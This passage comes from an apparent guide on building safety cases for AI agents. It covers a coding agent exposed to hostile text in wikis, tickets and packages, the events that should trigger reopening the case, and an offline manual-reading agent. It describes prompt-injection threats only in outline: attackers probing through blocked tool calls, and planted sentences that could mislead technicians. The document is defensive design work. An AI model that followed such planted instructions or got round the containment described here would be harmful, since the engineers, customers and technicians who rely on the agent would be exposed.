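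The domain list provides only part of the evidence for one of the six premises, the one about what the proxy allows. The remaining evidence for all six comes from account permissions, the container, the repository's rules and the company's staff.

Barrett and colleagues point out that safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, so a decision-maker also needs to know how confident to be. If the four premises about theft are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 98.7% confidence in each premise. That is demanding, but less so than the 99.7% per part that the sixteen-part argument about trusted sources needed.

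The claim about customers is easier to defend because the company says only that an engineer has "approved" each change, which the repository's settings can enforce. To say that each change was "safe", the company would need evidence of how often engineers miss a hidden flaw, which it doesn't have. A reviewer who wants the stronger promise should ask the company to collect that evidence, for example by planting harmless errors in proposed changes and counting how many the engineers find.

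Neither claim depends on the wiki, tickets or packages being free of hostile text. The company still has good reason to keep checking them, because fewer attacks will then reach the agent and fewer bad changes will reach the engineers. It could add a separate, weaker claim that outsiders' text normally reaches the agent only after an employee has approved or rewritten it.

The company should also explain why it is using an agent for this job. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, including the NCSC, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies would call their source code sensitive. If the company decides that the benefit is worth the risk, someone with the authority to accept that risk should sign the decision.

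### When to reopen the case

The same agencies warn about software that checks a permission only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. A safety case can go out of date in the same way. The company should reopen this one after:

- an update to the agent, its model, the proxy or the container
- a new tool, connector or allowlist entry
- a change to who can read or write in the wiki, the tracker or the repository
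- a new feature at GitHub or another supplier that forwards data or runs code
- a security incident at a supplier, or a change in who owns it
- a blocked request that nobody can explain

Most of these call for repeating the tests for the affected premises, which may take an hour. An unexplained blocked request deserves more attention. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal one early. Many blocked requests in a log could therefore mean both that the list is working and that somebody is looking for a way around it.

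If a premise turns out to be false, the company should stop the agent until it has fixed the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. They also define near misses, in which nothing went wrong but something easily could have. If the tracker had been emailing the agent's comments to customers for a week, that would be a near miss even if no comment had contained anything private.

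New kinds of attack can also add defeaters. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. Comments are due by 18 December. The company could compare the final version with its own table, and should record which version it used.

The claim expires on 1 March even if none of these events occurs. Somebody then has to repeat the checks and sign the claim again, or turn the agent off.

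### An offline agent with fixed documents

A safety case can reasonably make a much stronger claim about an agent that reads a fixed set of documents. Suppose a factory has an agent that answers technicians' questions from 50 maintenance manuals. It runs on a computer with no network connection and can open the manuals, but it can't change files or run commands. Before installation, two engineers each read all the text the agent will receive, including any that wouldn't appear on a printed page. The manuals average 60 pages, so at a minute a page the review takes each engineer 50 hours. The factory then records a hash of every file, and the software rejects any file whose hash doesn't match.

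The factory can nearly justify the claim that no attacker's instructions reach this agent. The agent reads only manuals that the engineers have reviewed and questions that technicians type. The hashes keep the manuals from changing, so the review doesn't go out of date as a review of a live website does.

Some doubt remains because both engineers could miss a planted sentence, particularly if it looks like an ordinary maintenance step. A technician might also paste unreviewed text into a question, such as part of a supplier's email. Whoever maintains the computer could replace both a manual and its hash.

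If hostile text did get in, the agent could do little direct harm, since it can't send data or change anything. But it could still give a technician a false pressure limit, and the technician might act on it. The factory therefore can't claim that hostile text would be harmless. It could reduce the risk by having the software show the original page beside each answer and telling technicians to check every figure against that page.

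This makes the agent safer, but its information can be out of date. If a manufacturer issues a safety notice next month, the agent won't have it until the engineers have reviewed and loaded it. That delay may be acceptable for machines whose manuals change once a year, as long as technicians receive urgent notices another way. The same approach wouldn't work for the coding agent, which has to read each new ticket to do its job.
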